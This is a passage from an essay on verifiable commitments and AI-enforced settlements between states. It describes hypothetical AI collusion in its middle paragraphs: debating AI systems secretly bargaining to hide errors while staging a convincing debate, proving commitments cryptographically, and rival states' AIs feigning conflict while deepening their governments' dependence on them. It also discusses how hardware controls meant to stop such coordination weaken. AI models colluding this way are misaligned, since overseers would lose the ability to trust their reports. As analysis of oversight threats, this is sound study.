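If everyone votes honestly, both projects fail by two votes to one. But A and B can agree to support each other's project, and verifiable commitments ensure that neither backs out after its own project passes. Both projects then pass. A and B gain 2 each and C loses 8, although nobody has broken the voting rule.

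AI systems might make similar agreements against the people they serve. *Proof of Collusion* considers a proposal to make AI safer by having two systems debate and expose each other's errors. This relies on the systems having opposed goals. If each could prove that it would keep a secret bargain, they might both hide the errors that matter while staging a convincing debate. Cryptography could help them, for example by converting a huge proof into a form that another system can check by reading a few random pieces. Similarly, the AI systems of two rival states could quarrel in public while approving every project that made their governments more dependent on them.

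One reply to the essay is that the necessary tools, especially formal verification of neural networks, will probably come too late to matter, because by then people will have either learned to control advanced AI or failed. The same tools would also make AI safety much easier, because people could use them to check AI systems for hidden aims. The reply is fair when applied to mathematical proofs of what a whole network will do, but it is less reassuring if powers deliberately build equipment to verify their treaties well before they can interpret their own AI systems.

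Another comment on the essay describes a practical advantage for overseers. To convince a partner, an AI would have to prove that the program it shows is the one in charge, perhaps with secure chips and audits of the factories that make them. People control that hardware for now. They could limit the veto programs to exchanging votes and signatures, record every exchange, and deny the larger systems any means of proving what they are running. But this control weakens as a state lets the same systems manage its hardware. The restrictions also don't stop systems from cooperating without proof, as copies of one model might if each expected the other to reason as it did.

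### Fixing today's distribution of power

A settlement can also be honest, verified and unfair to everyone who took no part in negotiating it. Its weights reflect what each power could threaten or offer when it signed, and an AI enforcer could uphold them long after the reasons for them had disappeared. The United Nations Security Council is a milder example. Its five permanent members have held vetoes since 1945, and no amendment to the UN Charter can take effect unless all five ratify it. The Council gained four elected seats in 1965, but the number of permanent seats has not changed.

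Governments can lose their ability to enforce an old bargain through revolutions, economic decline or the deaths of their leaders. AI systems that maintain a settlement might remove these opportunities for change. If the systems were loyal to particular leaders, citizens of the signing states might have no more influence over the rule than people in countries that never took part.

Defenders of a settlement can reply that going without one would not keep the future open, because a power that won a war or gained a decisive advantage could fix the distribution of power by itself, probably on worse terms for everyone else. The parties might also want people to be able to change their minds later, and so leave politics, culture and most economic questions out of the agreement. A rule that covers only a few irreversible steps takes much less away from later generations than one that divides the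 world's resources.

The reply is persuasive for a narrow rule, but narrow agreements may expand. Powers that trust one enforcement system will be tempted to use it for their other disputes, and each extension may look harmless to the signatories. They could require a new vote on each extension, reserve some voting weight for states that join later, and publish all commitments so that their own citizens can object. The signatories would have to accept these limits while they still had the power to refuse them.
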